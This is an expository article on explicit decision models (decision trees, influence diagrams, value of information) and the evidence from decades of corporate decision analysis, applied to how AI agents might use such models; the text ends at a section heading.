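# Giving AI Agents Explicit Decision Models: Evidence from Decades of Applied Decision Analysis

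## What an explicit decision model is

An explicit decision model is a written description of a choice that sets out the options, the uncertain events with their probabilities, and the value of each possible outcome. Anyone who accepts those inputs can calculate which option does best on average. In decision analysis, analysts build these models with the people who must decide and explore the results with them. They have done this since the 1960s for companies, government departments and doctors. Researchers now also give decision models to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands, sending email or moving money. An agent is usually a language model (a program that has learned to produce text) with access to software tools.

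### Harvard and Stanford

Decision analysis grew out of statistics and operations research, which scientists developed in the Second World War to help the armed services plan. In 1957 Howard Raiffa moved from Columbia to Harvard, where he met Robert Schlaifer, who taught statistics at the Business School. Most statisticians then accepted a probability only as a long-run frequency. A manager deciding whether to launch a product has no long run to count, so the two men asked experts for their judgement instead. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis*, his memoir of the field, that they and their students collected probabilities from design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated readily but were too sure of themselves. Ranges that should have captured the true value half the time captured it about a third of the time. Elicitation is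 the analysts' term for obtaining a model's structure, probabilities and values from people or, nowadays, from a language model.

Many of Raiffa's business students were bright but knew little mathematics, so he drew nearly every problem as a branching diagram and became known as "Mr. Decision Tree". In 1964 he began teaching a course in decision analysis.

Ronald Howard, an electrical engineer from MIT, joined Stanford in 1965. Four of his colleagues recall in *Engineering Good Decisions* (OR/MS Today, 2026) that a participant in a seminar at General Electric asked him whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard answered "Of course" and spent the night wondering how. He later coined the term "decision analysis" for bridging theory and practice, and used it in print in 1966. Raiffa had independently chosen the same name. Also in 1966, the Stanford Research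 Institute (SRI) set up a Decision Analysis Group as a kind of teaching hospital for the field, with James Matheson as its head and Howard as its main academic member.

Raiffa came to regret neglecting, in his 1968 textbook, how to identify the problem, specify the objectives and generate the options, because he had been so taken with the mathematics. These steps concern a model's scope, meaning which options, events and objectives it includes. In *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, a textbook in the Stanford tradition, the consultants McNamee and Celona (2008) likewise call it a common mistake to equate decision analysis with drawing trees and diagrams. They write that many analyses never reach the point of needing a tree.

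### Trees and expected utility

A decision tree is a decision model drawn as branches, with choices and chance events in the order they occur. Squares mark choices, circles mark chance events, and each path ends in a value. Time runs from left to right, so the decision-maker already knows whatever is to the left of a square when making that choice.

To compare the options, the analyst needs one number for each, and the usual number is expected utility: the value of an option's possible outcomes, averaged with their probabilities as weights. For an option *a* and possible outcomes *s*,

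EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if one chooses *a*, U(*s*) is the value of that outcome, and Σ means that one adds up the products over all outcomes. The rule is to pick the option with the highest total.

Utility need not equal money. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 50% chance of $2.1 million, and a utility function can express that by giving the second million less weight than the first. McNamee and Celona consider expected monetary value good enough for most business decisions, because the stakes are usually small compared with the company's total worth.

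### The server update

Suppose an AI agent looks after a payment server. A security update has come out, and the agent can install it now or postpone it for a week. The update is faulty with probability 0.05, and a faulty update causes an outage that costs $40,000. Postponing leaves a security hole open, with a 0.01 chance of a breach that costs $100,000. As a tree:

- **Install now**
  - the update is faulty (0.05): outage, cost $40,000
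  - the update is sound (0.95): no cost
- **Postpone for a week**
  - attackers break in (0.01): breach, cost $100,000
  - nobody breaks in (0.99): no cost

The analyst solves a tree from right to left, replacing each chance event with its average and keeping the best branch at each choice. This procedure is called rollback. Installing has an expected cost of 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000. Postponing has an expected cost of 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000. With utility as the negative of cost, postponing has the higher expected utility.

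Sensitivity analysis tests how firm that answer is by changing the model's inputs to see whether the recommended option changes. The two options tie when the probability of a fault is 0.025, since 0.025 × $40,000 = $1,000. An engineer who thinks updates from this vendor fail one time in fifty (0.02) should install the update. People whose estimates fall anywhere between 0.03 and 0.5 don't need to agree on an exact figure, because the choice is the same throughout that range.

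The tree also leaves a lot out. It includes no risk or cost for installing the update a week later, and it omits the possibility that an engineer on duty could reverse a bad installation in ten minutes. Whoever drew the four branches made these omissions, and calculations based on those branches won't reveal them.

### The same choice as an influence diagram

An influence diagram is a decision model drawn as a network of decision, chance and value nodes. Its arrows show what depends on what and what is known when each decision is made. The server's diagram has four nodes: a rectangle for the decision, *Install or postpone*; two ovals for the chance events, *Fault* and *Breach*; and an octagon for the value, *Cost*. Arrows run from the other three nodes to *Cost*, which depends on them all. Another arrow runs from the decision to *Breach*, because the chance of a breach is 0.01 if the agent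 postpones and zero if it installs. The numbers are stored in tables attached to the nodes.

An arrow into the decision node would mean something different. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, stresses that it shows what the decision-maker will have observed before choosing, and that people often misread it as showing what the decision "depends upon". No arrow runs from *Fault* to the decision, so the agent must choose without knowing whether the update is faulty. The arrows may never form a loop. Without its decision and value nodes, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, which consists of uncertain variables, their dependencies and their probabilities.

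For a problem this small, the tree is easier to read, but the influence diagram was developed for larger ones. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) traces its first use to 1973, when analysts were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to find out what the US Defense Intelligence Agency's information was worth, and had too many scenarios for a tree. (Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention a little later, to the mid-1970s.) Each additional yes-or-no event adds one node to a diagram but can double the number of paths in a tree, so twenty events can produce more than a million paths.

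At first, analysts converted their diagrams into trees to solve them. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, which Shachter published in the 1980s, removed that step with an algorithm that works directly on the diagram. The algorithm deletes nodes one at a time, averaging over the possible values of each chance node and recording the best option at each decision node. On the server diagram, it would average over *Breach* and *Fault*, get $2,000 and $1,000, and record "postpone". It can solve any well-formed diagram without human help, which is important when a machine uses the model.

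### What information is worth

The agent might be able to test the update on a spare machine first. Whether the test is worth running depends on the value of information, which is how much the expected result would improve if the agent could resolve an uncertainty before choosing.

The simplest case is perfect information, where a test always reveals whether the update is faulty. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from *Fault* to the decision. The test shows a sound update with probability 0.95, and the agent installs it at no cost. It shows a faulty one with probability 0.05, and the agent postpones, at an expected cost of $1,000. The overall expected cost falls from $1,000 to 0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, so the information is worth $950.

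No real test of the update can be worth more than that, because real tests are sometimes wrong. If a trial on the spare machine would cost $1,200 in staff time, the agent should skip it.

McNamee and Celona work through a larger example, in which a company must bid for a contract without knowing its rival's bid. The company's best bid has an expected profit of $65,000. If it knew the rival's bid in advance, its expected profit would be $95,000, so knowing the bid is worth $30,000. The company would change its own bid only if the rival bid high, which has a probability of 0.15, and the change would earn an extra $200,000 (0.15 × $200,000 = $30,000). Information has value only if it could change the choice. In the server example, learning that the update is sound changes the choice and saves $1,000, and this happens 95 times in 100.

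The diagram as drawn can't be used to calculate what it would be worth to know about the breach. An arrow from *Breach* to the decision would close a loop, because the breach depends on whether the agent postpones. Shachter's remedy is to separate what the decision-maker controls from what it does not. Here, that means replacing the uncertain *Breach* with whether attackers will try this hole during the week, which has a probability of 0.01 whatever the agent does. An attack on a server without the update then always causes a breach. If the agent knew that an attack was coming, it would install the update at an expected cost of $2,000. If it knew that none was coming, it would postpone at no cost. The expected cost falls to 0.01 × $2,000 = $20, which makes this knowledge worth $980.

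Knowing both facts is also worth $980, assuming that faults and attacks are independent. Once the agent knows about the attack, the fault no longer matters, because even a faulty update costs $40,000, less than the $100,000 cost of a certain breach. The value of knowing both facts is therefore not the sum of their separate values, and a designer who prices each test separately can easily overpay.

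### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose the agent postpones, and on the third day attackers break in. The company loses $100,000. Was postponing a mistake?

Decision analysts would say no, provided that the inputs represented what the company knew. McNamee and Celona define a good decision as one that is logically consistent with the options, information and values that the decision-maker brought to it, and a good outcome as one that the decision-maker likes. Under uncertainty, a good decision will sometimes have a bad outcome. In this case, the model included from the start a 0.01 probability that postponing would end in a breach. A written model helps because it records the inputs before anybody knows the result. A reviewer can then dispute the 0.01 and still agree that the agent chose correctly given that figure.

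McNamee and Celona grant that results are a fair test of decisions in routine operations, where uncertainty is low and bad results usually do point to bad decisions. A server agent's work only partly fits this description. The result of any single update is uncertain, but after 400 updates the owner can check whether about 20 were faulty, as a probability of 0.05 implies. The definition also counts a choice as consistent when it follows from a bad model, such as a tree that omits the one event that mattered.

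### Rules, prompts and learned values

The most common alternative to giving an agent a decision model is giving it a written rule, such as "install security updates within 24 hours". Such a rule goes straight from the situation to the action, with no probabilities or costs in between. It is easy to write and check. A decision model can also produce a rule. The server model, for example, can be reduced to "install if the probability of a fault is below 0.025". But that rule leaves out the reasons for the threshold. If the cost of an outage doubles during the Christmas season, the model's recommendation adjusts as soon as someone enters the new figure, while the rule's threshold stays at 0.025 until someone remembers how it was derived and updates it.

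Another alternative is to prompt the language model to think carefully before it acts. Such a prompt can come quite close to decision analysis. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes prompts that spell out the expected-value calculation with worked cases, such as a fixed cost of 50 against a 20% chance of losing 300. But the language model still has to supply the probability and do the arithmetic, and it may not act on the result. The written reasoning also may not be what produces the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked how likely the eventual action was at successive points in the agents' written reasoning. In the median case, the model had committed to its action 49% of the way through, so about half of the text came after the choice. With an explicit decision model, people can inspect the calculation that produced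 the recommendation.

Finally, a neural network can pick up something like probabilities and values in training, without anyone writing them down. Researchers then have to infer them from behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) starts from the expected-utility rule but, because exact maximisation may be too strict a standard, also allows for agents that only choose better options more often than worse ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) checks for consistency by giving a language model the same decision in different forms. It might tell the model to act if the probability exceeds 33%, tell it that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet at 2:1 odds. The three are equivalent for an expected-utility maximiser. An explicit model treats them alike by construction, but researchers have to test whether a trained network does.

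### Advising, steering, and where the model sits

Raiffa described his own outlook as "prescriptive, advice-giving", and nearly all of decision analysis has worked that way: a model's result is advice, and a person makes the decision after seeing it. For example, a model might show that postponing a security update costs $1,000 less on average. An engineer who remembers that attackers used the same vulnerability against a competitor yesterday can install the update anyway, so the model's error does little harm.

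A model steers when its result determines or limits what a machine does. The agent computes $2,000 and $1,000 and postpones, and nobody involved has heard about the competitor. The idea of such systems predates language models. In *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988), Howard hoped that "intelligent decision systems" would spread the benefits of the field more widely. The main difficulty in applying the field's record to AI agents is judging how far it carries over to steering, since it was built up mostly by advising.

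Designers can put a decision model in three places in an agent, and how tightly it binds the agent depends on the place.

The loosest arrangement is to put the decision model in the agent's prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model builds an influence diagram from the task instructions and the available actions. A program checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. Another step converts it to text that lists and describes each node and arrow, and puts this text before the agent's prompt. The agent is then instructed to find its place in the diagram and reason about the consequences of its next action. No solver computes an expected utility. The language model reads the diagram and still makes the choice, so the diagram is closer to advice than to steering.

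A model can also work as a check, a separate component that examines each action the agent proposes before it is carried out. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a large and growing body of such runtime guardrails, which block an action, rewrite it or refer it to a higher authority. *DreamGuard* (2026), for example, predicts the next state of the agent's environment, scores the hazard, and can hold or block the step. Its predictions come from a trained network, so it is not an explicit decision model. A decision model used as a check would compare the expected loss from installing an update with that from postponing it, and stop the installation if postponing was better. Such a check applies only to actions the agent proposes, so it can't help if the agent fails to propose an urgent update.

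A decision model controls an agent most directly when it picks the action. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a solver computes an agent's recurring decisions from estimated probabilities and stated costs, and the agent reuses those decisions. The paper contrasts this with several earlier methods that also aim at expected-utility decisions but call the language model at every decision, for the probabilities, the values or the choice itself. For any such agent, what the decision model controls is therefore a separate question from who or what supplied its numbers.

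### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on decision models is uneven, and much of it comes from organisations that were not considering AI. Company accounts and surveys can show whether managers kept using decision analysis and what they believe they gained from it, but they seldom show what would have happened without it. Practitioners' case reports give more detail on how people used a model to settle a problem and when the model was "requisite", the psychologist Lawrence Phillips's word for just sufficient, but the analysts who write these reports mostly choose their own cases. Experiments can measure what people leave out of a model, but in simpler conditions than those of real work. Records of model building show how many hours and separate judgements a model takes.

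The nearest precedent for steering is machines that acted on a built-in decision model long before language models existed, though usually in narrow domains. Evidence about maintenance, which means keeping a model's structure, probabilities and values correct as the world and its owner's aims change, comes from what happened to models after their builders stopped working on them. The most direct evidence comes from recent tests in which language-model agents use decision models, or language models build them. These tests can compare the same agent with and without a decision model, which the company records almost never allow. However, they use benchmark tasks over short periods, so a decision model has little time to go out of date.

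## Company accounts and surveys of decision analysis

### Kodak, SmithKline Beecham and Chevron

Few researchers have tried to measure what a company gains from decision analysis. *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999* (Clemen and Kwit, 2001) estimates from Kodak's own records that decision analysis contributed around a billion dollars over the ten years.

They also explain that such figures are scarce because most decision analysis projects are one-off. Kodak could enter a new business or stay out of it, but it couldn't do both and compare the results. Putting a dollar value on an analysis means estimating what the company would have earned without it, which nobody can observe.

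On top of the billion, Clemen and Kwit mention benefits that were not given a monetary value, such as more careful thinking about strategies and alternatives, a better grasp of risk and the use of systematic principles. In her doctoral thesis, *Risk, Uncertainty and Investment Decision-Making in the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry*, Macmillan (2000) credits them with using in-depth interviews as well as documents to capture these softer effects. She adds, as they did, that results from a single company can't be generalised.

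The drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, used decision analysis to divide its development budget among drug projects. Parnell and Bresnick (2013), in *Introduction to Decision Analysis*, quote an account that Sharpe and Keelin published in 1998. Top managers had set out to cut the budget. After the analysis, they believed the new set of projects was worth $2.6 billion (30%) more than the old one for the same investment. They also believed the return on further spending had risen from 5:1 to 15:1, so they raised the budget by more than half.

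Managers who meant to cut spending clearly ended up increasing it. The $2.6 billion is much less certain, because it is the difference between two estimates of what unfinished drugs would eventually earn, made before anyone knew which drugs would pass their trials. Parnell and Bresnick call the result "a dramatic increase in shareholder value", but the passage they quote supports only the managers' belief that the portfolio was worth more.

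Chevron's estimate of the benefit is the largest and the least well supported. Parnell and Bresnick report that the oil company had used decision analysis for its major decisions for 20 years, including more than 40 projects with investments of over $1 billion. Larry Neal of Chevron put the benefit at $100 billion over ten years, a hundred times the Kodak estimate over the same length of time. Parnell and Bresnick cite an online video as their source and give no calculation. Neal's colleague Frank Koch said that the analyses added little cost and that the benefits far outweighed what Chevron spent on training and software.

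Public bodies can't report profits, but outsiders sometimes judge their recommendations. In 2005 the US Army used 40 measures of military value to help choose which bases to close or reorganise. The review commission accepted 95% of the Army's proposals, compared with 86% across all the defence agencies. The Army expected net savings of $7.6 billion over twenty years. Closing bases would have saved money under almost any method of choosing them, so only an unknown part of that sum is due to decision analysis.

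### Kodak's bankruptcy

Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. This doesn't refute Clemen and Kwit's estimate of how much decision analysis had added, though it makes Kodak an awkward example to cite in the method's favor. A company can be a billion dollars better off than it would otherwise have been and still run out of money twelve years later. Digital cameras destroyed most of the market for film, and perhaps no choice among the projects of the 1990s could have made up for that.

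Kodak had not ignored digital technology either. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey* describes a 1976 copier, the first in its industry with a microprocessor, and the dozens of digital products that followed over the next three decades. Managers also set up start-ups, bought a pharmaceutical company, sold businesses unrelated to imaging and at one point invited other companies to buy Kodak itself.

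Still, the bankruptcy weakens the estimate in one respect. A 1997 analysis of a new film product, for example, would have counted profits that Kodak expected well into the 2000s. If those profits never arrived, the real gain may have been smaller than estimated, and an article published in 2001 couldn't have corrected for this.

The other difficulty is that adding up gains project by project measures only how well Kodak chose among the options in front of it. Kodak could have made excellent choices between film products for a decade without anyone modelling how the company would survive without film.

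James Matheson, the first head of SRI's Decision Analysis Group, blamed Kodak's management for the company's bankruptcy. In *Kodak joins the pantheon of “Brain Dead” companies*, published in his consulting firm's newsletter the month after the filing, he wrote that Kodak had failed to look at its business from the outside, to trace how changes among customers and competitors would affect it, and to embrace uncertainty. He thought it should have managed a portfolio of innovations and expected many of them to fail.

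With this diagnosis, a founder of the field comes close to admitting that ten years of decision analysis hadn't taught Kodak's top managers its main lesson. But he made it in hindsight, and his firm sold software for managing portfolios. Kodak's start-ups, acquisitions and digital products also look much like the portfolio he recommended.

### The published applications

Most of what outsiders know about decision analysis in practice comes from articles by the analysts themselves. Corner and Kirkwood collected those published from 1970 to 1989. Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner (2002) searched sixteen journals for *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990−2001* and found 86 more. Of these, 40 appeared in *Interfaces*, a journal devoted to practical applications.

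The two surveys together list 172 applications, 86 from each period, so the average rose from about four a year to about seven. *Perspective on Decision Analysis Applications, 1990–2001*, the companion article on trends, also concludes that the rate of publication had increased. Both rates are tiny for a method about which such large claims are made, but published articles are a poor guide to how often it is used. Parnell and Bresnick point out that practitioners rarely publish because their results are confidential and they have no time and little incentive to write.

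Cabantous, Gond and Johnson-Cramer (2010), in *Decision theory as practice*, studied how analysts turn an organisation's choice, which rarely comes with defined options and probabilities, into something a person can calculate. They read 58 of the 172 articles, all from *Interfaces*, coded the text by stage of work, and interviewed ten of the analysts, who had written 15 of the articles between them.

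Decision analysis begins with contextualisation, which means turning a messy situation into a problem with distinct options and outcomes. At the biotechnology company Amgen, for example, an analyst assembled a team from clinical development, finance, marketing, regulatory affairs, manufacturing and other departments to plan the development of a new drug. The team used tables to narrow some 10,000 possible combinations of choices to eight strategies, then drew influence diagrams to work out what it needed to know about each. Other situations hardly fitted the method, and one analyst resorted to a decision tree with a single branch. The people involved usually had to meet or hold workshops to negotiate what went into the model, and analysts often had to consult technicians and support staff as well as managers.

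The next step is quantification. Accounting systems supplied some of the numbers, but no company records its utility function, and few record probabilities. For a study of how the United States should replace the tritium in its nuclear weapons, analysts convened three panels of about ten specialists each to judge how far each option might fall behind schedule. In another case, the managers were so uncomfortable with probabilities that the analyst dropped a planned simulation and used optimistic and pessimistic values instead.

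At the oil company Amoco, analysts needed managers to say how much weight each objective should carry in choosing what to sell at service stations. They built a model of the objectives and products out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set of sticks and wooden balls. An analyst named Lund brought the model to a meeting, where the managers stood around it and put a number on each ball.

The final stage, calculation, was mostly desk work with spreadsheets and simulation programs and required little contact with others. By then people had settled on the options, probabilities and values that determine the answer. A solver can do the calculation for an AI agent, but not the interviewing and negotiating that came before it.

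Cabantous and colleagues picked cases that experts in the field regarded as rational decisions. Their study can therefore explain how such decisions come about, but it can't be used to estimate how often attempts to make them succeed.

### Whether companies kept using it

A few of the 58 articles describe software or procedures that the organisation kept using. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that such lasting effects were rare, though they hadn't designed the study to count them.

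Matheson, Matheson and colleagues (2007), themselves decision analysts, reach a similar conclusion in *From Decision Analysis to the Decision Organization*. They write that decision analysis worked well for large, one-of-a-kind problems, and that many organisations claim to have made millions from it. But they report that, with "a few important exceptions", companies' internal decision analysis groups did not last. The analysts often became staff without power, "delighted when the executive occasionally calls on them".

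Their explanation starts with how the field began. Analysts came in from outside to help executives who already knew they faced a hard choice and wanted a better way to make it. Once the choice was made, the analysts had to wait for another such executive, while the company made its ordinary decisions as before. Matheson and colleagues want analysts instead to apply the same tools continuously to the whole pattern of an organisation's decisions. Chevron, which had applied the method to its major projects for two decades, seems to be one of the exceptions.

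Some prominent early supporters of decision analysis also pulled back from it. General Motors had been among the leading corporate users but had cut back by 2002. Harvard Business School, where Raiffa and Schlaifer developed their version of the method, stopped requiring its MBA students to learn it, although Raiffa later said the school planned to restore it to the core curriculum.

These retreats don't prove that the method failed. A group can close because its sponsor has left or the company is cutting staff, and a company whose planners have learned the method may no longer need a separate group. Kodak's bankruptcy is also weak evidence against using decision analysis, just as General Motors' later government bailout is weak evidence against giving it up.

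Ralph Keeney, another pioneer of the field, estimated how widely decision analysis is used. Newman, Begg and Welsh (2018), in *Why are decisions for oil and gas projects not always made the way...*, report his numbers. He thought that out of 10,000 decisions, 1,000 deserve careful thought, 40 get any systematic thought and 10 get a quantitative analysis. Of those 1,000, he would have given 50 a complete decision analysis and 200 a partial one, and settled the other 750 by clear thinking along the same lines.

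Keeney's figures are guesses, and they are interesting mainly because he was an enthusiast for decision analysis. He wanted five times as many quantitative analyses, yet he thought only one in twenty of the decisions worth careful thought called for a full analysis. A designer who built a full decision model for everything an agent does would go far beyond what he recommended.

### Oil and gas surveys

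Oil and gas companies were among the first to adopt decision analysis. They regularly invest large sums without knowing how much oil is in the ground or what it will sell for, so if the method improves results anywhere, it should do so in this industry.

Newman and colleagues first interviewed 34 senior people from six companies, who averaged 29 years in the industry, and then ran a larger online survey. They asked about decision analysis and about "decision quality", a simpler version used to check whether a decision has features such as an appropriate frame, creative alternatives and reliable information. About 90% of respondents said that companies should use these methods for key project decisions, but only around 50% said that companies did.

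The researchers tested six possible reasons for the gap and found support for three. People didn't understand the methods well, they relied on experience and judgement, and their projects ran to a schedule. Newman and colleagues doubt that experience is a good substitute for the methods in this industry. Intuition improves with frequent practice and quick feedback, but an oil project can take several years from the final investment decision to the start of production, and the next project is usually quite different.

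An earlier survey, *Perceived Value and Popularity of Decision Analysis Tools in Upstream Asset Valuations* (2012), asked people which tools they used and how satisfied they were with them. In the 308 responses, use and satisfaction mostly went together, but some well-established tools had trouble gaining acceptance even though their users valued them. Larger companies used several of the tools more than smaller ones did.

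These surveys measure opinion and use, but Macmillan also asked whether the companies that used more decision analysis performed better. She conducted interviews at 27 of the 31 companies then operating oil and gas fields in the United Kingdom, and ranked 20 companies by their use of 14 techniques and practices. A company got two points for using something routinely, one for using it partly and none for not using it, for a maximum of 28. She then ranked the companies on seven measures of performance, including proved reserves, return on equity, market value and an outside firm's valuation of their British assets.

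Macmillan compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 if two rankings put the companies in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and lies near 0 if they are unrelated. *Decision Making in upstream*, a summary in the trade journal PDM, reported that most of the results suggested a positive association. Macmillan herself wrote of "strong positive correlations" between the use of decision analysis and various measures of success.

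This is the closest the company evidence comes to testing whether decision analysis improves company performance, but it has serious weaknesses. Several of the performance measures largely reflect size. Macmillan uses market value as a measure of size and proved reserves as a proxy for it, and she also ranks the companies by number of employees. Large companies can afford specialists and software, and the later survey of 308 people found that large companies use more of the tools. Size alone could therefore explain part of the correlation.

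Timing is also a problem, because an oil investment can take up to fifteen years to pay back. A company's profits in 1998 therefore depended partly on choices it had made before it routinely used decision analysis. For this reason, Macmillan included a valuation of the companies' British assets, which took account of recent exploration but left out their assets elsewhere.

The scores also cover a narrow range, from 3 to 17 out of 28. Much of the total came from basic practices such as discounting future income, for which 19 of the 20 companies earned full marks. No company used simulation to work out the economics of fields already in production. The study therefore compares moderate users with light ones. Some companies also did not fit the pattern. One with 15 points was among the three lowest for market value, number of employees and value of British assets.

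Macmillan says that a study of this kind can't establish cause. Successful companies may have more money to spend on analysis, or good managers may both choose good projects and hire analysts. PDM's summary ends with the claim that the thesis had "demonstrated" a positive contribution to performance, which is more than a correlation can support.

One person she interviewed described using simulation to produce a full range of possible results, but colleagues asked for the expected value and ignored the rest. "So sometimes I question why we do it," this person said. A company where this happened would still have scored points for using simulation.

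### How far to trust the reported gains

Robert Clemen, who later co-wrote the Kodak study, suggested in 1999 why there was so little research on the results of decision analysis. "Asking whether decision analysis works is risky," he wrote in a passage that Macmillan quotes. "What if the answer is negative?" If it were, consultants and teachers could lose clients, standing or even their jobs.

The analysts who did the work also wrote most of the published cases. In cases that Keefer and colleagues summarise, one analyst credits a system for managing oil and gas assets with adding hundreds of millions of dollars, and a group describing the Gas Research Institute's method for choosing projects "conservatively" estimates its long-term benefits in the tens of billions. Many articles in *Interfaces* come with a letter of endorsement from a manager. In one, a Kodak vice president wrote that the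 methods had "clearly led to better decisions" about entering and leaving businesses. These managers knew the companies well, but they had also approved the work. Cabantous and colleagues studied how analysts worked partly because they thought authors had less room to embellish their descriptions of the work than its consequences.

Published cases have almost certainly gone better, on average, than decision analyses as a whole, because an analyst whose advice went wrong has little reason to write it up and *Interfaces* asks for completed applications with their results and impacts. Failures occasionally become public, such as a study that led Ford to close parts depots it turned out to need. Confidentiality also keeps successes out of print, so the published total is a poor measure of how much good the method has done.

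There is also no comparison group. Macmillan considered an experiment that would randomly assign some companies to use decision analysis and others to do without it. She concluded that neither oil companies nor their shareholders would agree to risk performing worse than competitors for years.

The most basic difficulty is that analysts often estimate the value of an analysis with the same model that produced the advice. Suppose the server agent used to install every update immediately, but postpones updates once its owner gives it the decision model. In the model, the expected cost is $2,000 for each update installed immediately and $1,000 for each one postponed. After 400 updates, the owner uses these figures to report a saving of $400,000.

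But if the true probability of a faulty update is 0.02, not 0.05, installing immediately would have cost only $800 on average, and each postponement loses $200. Over 400 updates, the agent has cost its owner $80,000. The report would still show a saving of $400,000, because the same wrong probability was used both to make the decisions and to value them.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to make the error worse. When estimates are uncertain, an option may rank first because it is the best or because somebody overestimated it, so on average the chosen option does worse than estimated. The server's owner can learn the true fault rate over time, but SmithKline Beecham had one portfolio of drugs and never saw what the old portfolio would have earned.

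Even a correct valuation wouldn't prove that the analysis made any difference. The published reports are mostly short, ten pages on average in the *Interfaces* sample, and critics within the field complain that they seldom document what the decision-maker did differently. The satisfied client may be the staff member who commissioned the work, and the executive may already have decided. Some clients want a model to justify a choice or persuade other people of it, which can be legitimate, but then the company would have made the same choice without the analysis.

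Defenders of decision analysis can point to cases where a specific decision changed. Keefer and colleagues describe a major oil company that couldn't agree on what to do with a refinery it had shut down, after an ordinary economic analysis had been inconclusive. A probability tree strengthened the position of managers who wanted to keep the refinery until someone made a substantial offer, and they prevailed. At the Oglethorpe Power Corporation in Georgia, a two-week analysis helped persuade the company to give up a planned joint venture and negotiate directly with a Florida utility. In a study of emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants, managers lengthened the interval between scheduled cylinder replacements.

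In each of these cases the analysis seems to have changed what people did, which answers part of the complaint, but it is unclear whether they were right to change. Keeping the refinery was a good decision if the probabilities were sound, and the summary doesn't report whether a substantial offer ever came.

Defenders also argue that looking for changed decisions misses much of the benefit. Some members of the original Harvard team and some of their students, who went on to run companies or government bodies, said they rarely used the formal tools but that their training helped them with informal decisions. Clemen and Kwit also count clearer thinking among the benefits at Kodak. This kind of benefit is plausible but harder to check than the dollar figures, and it depends on a person who learns from building models and then decides without one. An AI agent that only carries out a model's recommendation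 does not get that training.

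## Practitioners' case reports and the requisite model

Company records and surveys contain little about what happens between the first meeting and the final choice, so the evidence has to come from analysts' descriptions of their own cases. Lawrence Phillips, an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics, has published such cases since 1982 and used them to develop a theory of how much modelling a decision needs.

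### When a model is sufficient

In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), Phillips defined a requisite model as one "whose form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem". The form is the model's structure, such as the branches of a decision tree, and the content is its probabilities and values. Whether a model is sufficient depends on who has the problem. Phillips's clients typically came to him uneasy because they disliked where their organisation stood and didn't know what to do about it.

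The analyst builds a first model with these people and shows them the result, which often surprises or annoys somebody. Phillips wants that person to speak up, because the model may omit something they know or their intuition may be wrong. The group changes the model, varies the disputed inputs in a sensitivity analysis and looks at the new result. Seeing what their judgements imply gives people new ideas about the problem, and those ideas go into the next version. In a later chapter, *Decision conferencing* (2006), Phillips writes that the gap between the model's results and people's intuitions drives the discussion.

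Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, gives two signs that a group can stop working on its model: the work no longer gives the participants new intuitions, and the person accountable for the decision no longer feels uneasy about what to do.

Suppose the owner of the payment server and an engineer look at the tree in which installing the update costs $2,000 on average and postponing it costs $1,000. The engineer objects that somebody on duty could reverse a bad installation in ten minutes. They add that possibility, which cuts the cost of a faulty update from $40,000 to $4,000. The expected cost of installing falls to $200, so the recommendation changes from postponing to installing. They try a few more numbers, nothing else occurs to them, and the owner is content to install. The tree is now requisite for this choice. It still leaves out the risk of installing the update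 a week later, but including that risk would only make postponing look worse.

A requisite model has to be good enough, but it doesn't have to contain everything that affects the outcome. Phillips doesn't call such a model optimal, because he thinks many of his clients' problems had no single best answer. He uses models to help people form a plan. He also distinguishes the idea from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that meets some preset standard. A satisficer can take the first option that is good enough, whereas people who build a requisite model still compare the options and apply the "good enough" standard to the model itself.

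### A safer product

In Phillips's first published case, the managing director of a British manufacturer wanted to replace the company's best-selling product with a safer design. The product brought in 70% of revenue, but it had nearly killed a user, and he feared the government would ban it. The board had turned him down for 11 months. According to *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), the original report of the case, the safer product would escape a ban but might lose customers to rival products that used microchips.

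Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and drew a decision tree with two options, keeping the old design or introducing the new one. The chance events included when the rival technology would become a threat, when the company's own version of it would be ready and how well the new product would sell. The managing director saw a draft and remembered that the company's previous launch had run into trouble, so Phillips added a branch for that possibility. The finished tree had 20 paths for the new product and 30 for the old one.

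Rollback gave the new product an expected value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million. Several directors disputed the probabilities and financial values, and Phillips tried their figures on a computer during the board meeting. The old product would have come out ahead only if three changes were made together. No director believed all three, and the board approved the new product.

The directors still disagreed about the future when they gave their approval, but they had learned that their disagreements didn't affect the choice, which they hadn't discovered in eleven months of arguing.

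The managing director also noticed that the new product would be worth £88.8 million if it had a clear launch, which had a probability of 0.6 in the tree. The old product was worth £77.2 million, so he asked whether he could justify spending up to the difference, £11.6 million, to guarantee a clear launch. Phillips said yes. But the company could expect £81.6 million from launching the new product without that spending, so the guarantee was worth at most £7.2 million.

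The managing director thought he could get close to a guarantee for less than half of the £11.6 million. The figures imply that a troubled launch was worth £70.8 million, since 0.6 × 88.8 + 0.4 × 70.8 = 81.6. Spending half that amount, £5.8 million, would have paid off only if it raised the probability of a clear launch to about 0.92. The slip did no obvious harm because a person would look at each quotation before paying it. A machine allowed to spend up to £11.6 million could have wasted £4.4 million.

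Phillips's account ends with the managing director hiring a design consultant. It doesn't include how the product sold.

### Decision conferences

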